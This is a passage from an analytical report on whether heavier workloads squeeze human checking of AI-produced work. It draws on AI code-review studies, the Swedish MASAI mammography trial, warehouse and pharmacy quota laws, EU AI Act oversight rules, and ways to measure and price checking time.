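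Monperrus would replace the human reviewer with several AI reviewers based on different models. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests and found that, of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four. This shows that the tools comment on different things, but not that they miss different errors, because some of the comments may have been wrong or trivial. Yang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by combining three reviews from different models. The combination found 66.8% of the bugs that people had caught, up from 65.6% with one model, and 52.8% of the bugs that people had missed, up from 49.0%. It more than tripled the cost and did slightly worse than combining three reviews from the same model.

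AI reviewers can also be misled by what the author writes. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had written, in both a code comment and the description of the change, that it worked as intended. An AI that misunderstands a request can clearly describe the wrong solution, and a second AI may then accept it. Small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggest that this risk is greatest for bugs that require specialist knowledge. Claude found every textbook bug, but AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the specialist ones.

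Automated checkers sometimes do checks that no human would have done. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, and several were impressed that the AI had found problems in the underlying code. One wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out." Osmani reports that Anthropic's tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%. An imperfect AI reviewer is better than no reviewer, provided people don't respond to its approval by skipping checks they would otherwise have done.

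### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can replace some human checking comes from breast cancer screening. In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

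*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The reading workload comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

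| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload, with two radiologists as 100 | 100 | 56 |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could explain that difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the AI method met their standard. It saved a lot of work, and there was no sign that it missed more cancers.

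The number of cancers found is harder to interpret. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European position paper argues that the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

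The saving came from dropping the second reading where it was least likely to help. About 90% of mammograms had one reading instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If 90 of 100 mammograms get one reading and ten get two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200. That saves 45%, close to the reported 44%, so the reported figure seems to count readings rather than minutes. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and these results don't suggest that radiologists could safely have read each one faster.

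This worked because the risk score was informative. In a study of past mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the model version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found and to 45.0% of interval cancers. Many interval cancers can't be seen at screening, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the AI and radiologists make the same errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at 119 interval cancer cases, and the radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 31%.

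AI can also direct extra checking to the people most likely to need it. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI classified as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who also had an MRI scan.

### Whether text and code meet the same conditions

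Using AI to read screening results doesn't increase the number of women due for screening, but using it to write produces many more drafts and code changes to check. With 44% fewer readings per item, people can check about 1.8 times as many items with the same number of readings. At the company that doubled its output per developer, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so a 44% cut in the reading for each one would still have left 74% more reading than before.

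Mammograms also resemble each other, and missed cancers usually come to light. Even so, an AI's past performance doesn't always carry over to new clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when hospitals in England tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, its thresholds needed adjusting. Code varies much more, and a wrong figure in a market report may never come to light. AI reviewers also change within months. Most newer models in Yang and colleagues' tests found more bugs, but some also missed bugs that older ones had caught.

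The mammography software assessed images that no AI had produced. An AI reviewer often checks work by a similar model, and may share the misunderstandings that led to that model's errors.

Risk scoring is perhaps the easiest part to copy. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes, in changes that mix several kinds of file, and when the bug depends on code outside the changed lines. A team could send such changes to human reviewers. Osmani already asks AI to sort incoming pull requests by risk and spends most of the reading time on the riskiest. But a risk score can't flag a requirement that nobody wrote down. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports review without people only for narrow changes that would do little harm if they went wrong.

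The conditions for checking template letters, like the insurer's in the earlier example, are close to those in mammography. Software can compare every name and amount with the customer database, and staff can read the letters that don't match or involve unusual claims. There is no such database for checking a business strategy, and mistakes in the strategy may take years to appear.

### How to test whether substitution is safe

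A fair test would compare AI with the checks people do at their current workload, not with those of a rested expert who has an hour to spare. If reviewers now get three minutes per item and miss half of the serious errors, an AI reviewer that misses 28% may be an improvement.

An organisation could randomly assign items to its usual human check, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone with people reading only the riskiest items. It would count the serious errors missed in each group and the human hours spent, including time on false alarms. As in MASAI, it should decide beforehand how much worse a result it would accept. If the human check and the AI-only check both miss 20% of errors and the organisation would accept no more than 25%, it needs about 800 errors in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the AI-only check is within that limit. The organisation can plant errors to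 reach that number, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so it should also track the errors that customers and colleagues report later.

To measure shared errors, people would need to check a random sample of items without seeing the AI's verdict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, in which radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, so the software couldn't influence how carefully they looked. A second sample, in which people see the verdict, would show whether they look less carefully once the AI has approved an item.

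Passing such a test would justify replacing human time with an automated checker only for that kind of work and that version of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI's researchers also checked for harm during the trial, and that their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found no decline in detection. A company could similarly start with low-risk items and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or raises the number of items.

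## Rules and practices that protect checking time

Where software can't replace human checks, employers and governments can limit how much work each person must do. If the pace of work is a choice, such limits should hold and leave more time for checking. But the ratchet and competition between firms give people reasons to evade them. Rules that cap the number of checks per person are rare. Pap smear screeners have such a cap, though CAP Today describes it as too high for most of them. Other rules on pace protect breaks and safety, ban certain targets, or let employers decide how long a check should take.

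### Warehouse quota laws

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022 and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* defines a quota as a standard that requires a certain speed or amount of work in a set time and can lead to discipline if a worker falls short. Employers must describe each quota in writing. Workers who think a quota kept them from taking breaks or working safely can ask for their own speed data from the past 90 days.

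The law sets no maximum speed. It only bans quotas that workers can't meet while taking their breaks, using the toilet and following safety rules. Suppose a packer has 480 paid minutes in a shift and needs 35 of them for rest breaks and the toilet. At 37 seconds per box, the other 445 minutes are enough for about 720 boxes, so a quota of 778, which assumes no breaks, would be illegal. If the employer allows only 30 seconds per box, a quota of 890 leaves the same 35 minutes and is legal unless the pace breaks a safety rule. The packer loses seven seconds per box, some of which might have gone into checking the contents.

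Washington state's law comes a little closer to protecting checking time, because it also requires employers to allow time to get and use necessary tools and safety equipment. A rule for AI-assisted work could similarly require targets to leave time for specific checks, such as comparing the figures in a draft with their sources.

Enforcement in California began with letters and visits. The *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office counts 168 reports of violations by December 2022, of which 93 alleged that a quota kept workers from working safely and 87 that it kept them from using the toilet. The office wrote to 1,105 employers, heard back from 361 and visited 654. By June 2024 it had cited Amazon and four other employers, and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices, according to Kuang (2024).

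California fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. Amazon had failed to give workers written quotas, so the fine didn't establish that the pace was too fast. Amazon appealed. It told the Los Angeles Times that it has no fixed quotas, because it judges each person over a long period in relation to the whole site's performance (*Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses*, 2024).

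The Labor Commissioner rejected that argument, but an employer could still try to use it to get around a quota law. Someone who has to stay out of the slowest 5% can't know the required speed in advance, because it depends on how fast colleagues work. A law that protected checking time would have to cover rankings as well as numerical targets, or offices could replace "20 reports a week" with "not among the slowest on the team".

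In 2026, Rhode Island became the seventh state with a warehouse quota law, according to *Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (Rhode Island Governor's Office, 2026). In Washington, the first citations went to a Safeway distribution center. *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2025) describes quotas that changed often and left no time to use the restroom outside scheduled breaks. The regulator also objected to the pace itself, finding that quotas in the produce department forced workers to lift heavy goods dangerously fast. The fines totaled just under $27,000, and Safeway appealed.

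There is little evidence about how well such rules work. At Amazon's warehouse in Shakopee, Minnesota, injuries that caused lost working time fell by 54% between 2020 and 2024, while the overall injury rate rose by 20%, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Amazon's Shakopee warehouse, new state law puts spotlight on worker safety* (2025). Minnesota's law took effect only in late 2023, so most of that period came before it. Amazon credits its own safety spending for the improvement. About half a dozen workers told the newspaper that the pace of work was the same as before the law or worse.

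No study appears to have compared the pace of work, or the number of mistakes, at warehouses with and without these laws. The size thresholds would make such a study possible, since California's law covers a single-site employer with 105 workers but not one with 95.

Opponents also point to costs. Yankee Institute's *Connecticut's Warehouse Mandate Is Getting National Attention for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) argues that compliance costs and legal risk will push companies to automate sooner or expand in other states. It predicts a gradual effect, seen in projects that companies never propose, which makes the prediction hard to test.

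### Pharmacists' quotas

California lets warehouses set quotas if they disclose them and leave time for breaks, but it has a stricter rule for pharmacists, whose work includes checking prescriptions for wrong drugs and doses. A 2021 law, SB 362, bans large pharmacy chains from measuring individual pharmacists and technicians against any fixed number or formula for prescriptions filled, services provided or revenue. The ban is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken incentives when an employer can count only part of a job.

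The law, California Legislature's *Chain community pharmacies* (2021), cites surveys of pharmacists to support the ban. In one, 83% said performance metrics had contributed to dispensing errors. In another, about 85% said their workload was too high. These are pharmacists' opinions, and the law cites no error rates at different workloads.

One of its findings does suggest how a quota could let errors through. According to this finding, pharmacists can find and correct prescription errors 89% of the time when they talk to patients about their medicines, but timed targets discourage these conversations. Taken at face value, this means that if 100 faulty prescriptions reach the counter, 11 errors remain when every patient gets a consultation and about 56 remain when only half do. Consultations are easy to skip because most customers would never know they should have had one.

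A chain can obey the quota ban and still leave pharmacists short of time. Suppose a store fills 300 prescriptions a day with 20 hours of pharmacists' time, which is four minutes each. If the chain cuts this to 15 hours, each prescription gets three minutes, even though nobody has set a quota. A later law, AB 1286, is meant to prevent this by letting the pharmacist in charge of a store make staffing decisions, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *California Expands No Pharmacist Left Alone Pharmacy Staffing Requirements*. That seems more useful for checking than the quota ban alone, because someone who can see how many prescriptions are waiting has a say over staffing.

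The ban also has gaps. It covers only chains with at least 75 stores in California, and a pharmacy can avoid a penalty by proving that someone used quotas against company policy, as Quarles' *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California* explains. Chains may still track each store's revenue, and a manager under pressure to raise it can pass that pressure on to staff without mentioning a number.

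Before a 2025 amendment, California's *Business and Professions Code section 4317.5* allowed fines of up to $150,000 for a violation of pharmacy law that resulted from a chain's written policy. But Horhor's *California Board of Pharmacy Sunset Bill Sent to Governor for Signature* describes legislative concerns about whether the state's pharmacy board could police large chains. No published study seems to have tested whether dispensing errors fell after the ban.

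### What European law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

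Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. A regulator could argue that someone with 20 seconds per job application lacks the necessary support, but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to decide how to use their own staff. An employer could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer with authority to reject the AI's advice and then assign that person more cases than they can read.

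The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt the police and border authorities. The Act sets no minimum time even for these checks. If an organisation adds the second check without adding staff, each person has half as long to look at each match.

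The duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. There is no enforcement record yet. Once the duties apply, organisations will have to keep the logs their systems generate for at least six months. If those logs record when an overseer opened and approved each case, an inspector could find the 20-second approvals.

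The EU's platform work directive comes closer to a rule about time. It covers companies that organise work through apps or websites, and EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively, and must protect those staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding an automated decision. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also bans automated systems that put undue pressure on platform workers, so it addresses the pace of work as well as checks on the software.

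"Enough staff" is still open to interpretation. If a platform makes 10,000 account decisions a month and has two reviewers who each work 150 hours, they have under two minutes for each decision. National regulators and courts will have to decide whether that is enough. Most office workers who check AI drafts fall outside the directive, though it may cover some people who rate AI answers through online platforms.

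### Caps on submissions

An organisation can limit how much work people receive to check, rather than how fast they check it. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 documents on how software projects are responding to AI coding agents. The response projects most often reported adopting was to restrict who may submit changes. GitHub now lets a project cap the number of open pull requests from people who can't change its code directly, with exceptions for trusted contributors. The terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and the browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers.

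Unlike a monthly quota, a cap on open requests adjusts to the reviewers' pace. Once contributors reach the cap, they can't open another request until someone deals with an earlier one. The cap can also limit delays, since the average wait equals the number of open requests divided by the number that reviewers finish per week. If reviewers finish ten a week and the cap holds the total at 20, the average wait is two weeks.

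Contributors can get around such a cap by packing several changes into one large request, so projects may need to limit request size too. The cap also doesn't guarantee careful reading, because maintainers can make room for new requests by approving old ones quickly. GitHub's cap wouldn't apply to most authors inside a company, because they can change the code directly. Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether restrictions improve review.

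Restricting contributions to protect reviewers' time mainly harms newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the changes. A project that turned them away would lose little code at first, but Treude and Baltes warn that it may later have fewer experienced people to review its code, because newcomers have traditionally earned the right to make changes through visible contributions.

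In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's announcement, calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reports that they rose again in October, to 42,152.

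Doubling in two years is growth of about 3% a month, so October's 4.4% is no sign that the cap slowed submissions. One month is too short to be sure, since submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen more without the cap. The cap also applies to each submitter separately, so four researchers who write papers together can take turns posting them and still post eight a month. It delays a careful researcher who finishes three good papers in one month, but not someone with two poor ones.

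### What reviewers say helps

Limits inside a company can be less formal. In the Microsoft survey, Newman and colleagues asked developers which practices they had used, or seen others use, to reduce problems with code review, and which two had helped most. About 640 answered. The table shows eight of the 14 practices.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
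| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors submit only changes that are ready | 41% | 15% |
| Teams block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
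| Reviewers get training or share tools and knowledge | 12% | 10% |

This ranking favors common practices because people chose from those they knew from experience. Among developers who knew each practice, about five in six put training in their top two, two-thirds put authors' own reviews in theirs, and just over a third put extra people or hours in theirs. However, few people had seen training, and someone who knows only two practices will tend to pick both.

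The modest score for extra people and hours counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers mainly lack time, but managers may have added too few hours to make a difference, or the new reviewers may not have known the code. Among reviewers' own habits, setting aside more time and being selective about what to look at tied for the highest score, although the estimates were too close for a firm ranking. These answers show what people found helpful, and Newman and colleagues didn't test whether any practice helped reviewers catch more errors.

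Even the top-ranked practice can take more of the team's time than it saves. If an author spends 15 minutes checking a change and saves the reviewer 10, the team loses five minutes per change, but the reviewers' queue gets shorter. Authors can also evade the rule by falsely claiming to have checked. One engineering manager in the study asks everyone to run an AI reviewer before submitting, then runs the same check again to see whether they did.

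Credit for reviewing is harder to design. Newman and colleagues suggest that companies mention review work in performance evaluations and judge it by several measures of quality instead of a single count. If managers only count reviews, a silent approval that took one minute earns as much credit as an hour of careful reading.

Reviewers also protect their time by concentrating on higher-level concerns such as design and intent. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted in this direction, and 14% disagreed. This saves time safely only if something else catches the errors in the lines they skip.

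These practices deal with work that arrives from other people. Ranganathan and Ye propose an "AI practice" that is also meant for people who speed up by choice. In the interview with Counts, Ye describes short pauses before major decisions, during which someone has to raise a counterargument. Teams would also handle non-urgent AI output in batches, protect periods for concentrated work, and set aside time to talk to each other.

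Pauses and protected periods could help with checks that take sustained attention, although the researchers haven't tested this. These breaks would also add some delay. If a team looks at AI output every four hours, for instance, an item that finishes at a random moment waits two hours on average. A protected hour is also easy to cancel in a busy week unless the manager lowers the output target to make room for it.

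### How to tell whether checks are being squeezed

Many of these practices depend on someone noticing that checks have become too short. No single measure can establish this, but three together can come close. An organisation can log how long people spend on each item, plant known errors, and have a second person recheck a random sample of approved items without hurrying. Suppose a team of five checkers gets these results before and after its workload doubles:

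| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked in the month | 400 | 800 |
| Average checking time | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Planted errors missed | 12 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Approved items in which a second check found an error | 8 of 200 | 8 of 200 |

The team spent 120 hours a month on checking in both March and June, so a record of total hours would show no change. But the share of planted errors that people missed doubled, from 20% to 40%. Second checks found errors in 4% of approved items both times, which could make the shorter checks seem harmless. If people miss natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 20% of drafts contained an error in March (4% divided by 0.2) and 10% did in June, so the improvement in drafts hid the decline in checking. Because there were twice as many items, the number approved with an error also doubled, from about 16 a month to 32.

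These figures don't prove that lack of time is the cause, because the checkers may have begun to trust the AI too much. To find out, the manager could return some randomly chosen checkers to their March workload for a few weeks. If they go back to missing 20% of planted errors, time was probably the problem. If they still miss 40%, training or a different way of presenting the drafts is likely to help more than a cap.

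Checking 200 items a second time, at 18 minutes each, takes 60 hours, half as much time as the team spends on its normal checks. A sample of 50 would take only 15 hours, but with a true error rate of 4% it could easily contain anywhere from zero to five errors.

People can also defeat the measures. Checkers may learn to recognise planted errors or leave a document open while they do something else. A manager might use the time log to identify "slow" checkers and press them to speed up, so a tool meant to protect checking time would add to the pressure on it. One safeguard would be to give checkers the right to see their own records, as California does for warehouse workers, so that they can show when a target has left them too little time.

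### The price of a limit

Every limit on pace reduces output, delays it or costs money for more staff. Suppose a team has 15 hours a day for checking and receives 60 items. One item in ten contains an error, and finding it takes 15 minutes on average. If the team checks all 60 for 15 minutes each, Lijo's search formula predicts about 2.2 missed errors a day. If a rule requires 30 minutes per item, the team can check only 30 items, and the formula predicts about 0.4 missed errors a day among them.

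The rule costs $6,000 a day in lost output and prevents 1.8 errors, so it saves money only if an average escaped error costs more than about $3,300. A bug in an office tool may cost much less, and a wrong dose far more. If 60 items keep arriving each day, the backlog grows by 30 a day until someone turns work away or hires more checkers.

A limit that covers only the riskiest items can reduce output much less than one that covers every item. Suppose the team can identify the riskiest 12 items, and these contain five of the day's six errors. It could reserve 30 minutes for each of the 12 and spend about 11 minutes on each of the other 48. It would still finish all 60 items in 15 hours, and about 1.1 errors would get through instead of 2.2. The benefit depends on how well the team can predict where the errors are, and on whether managers preserve the 30 minutes when the queue gets long.
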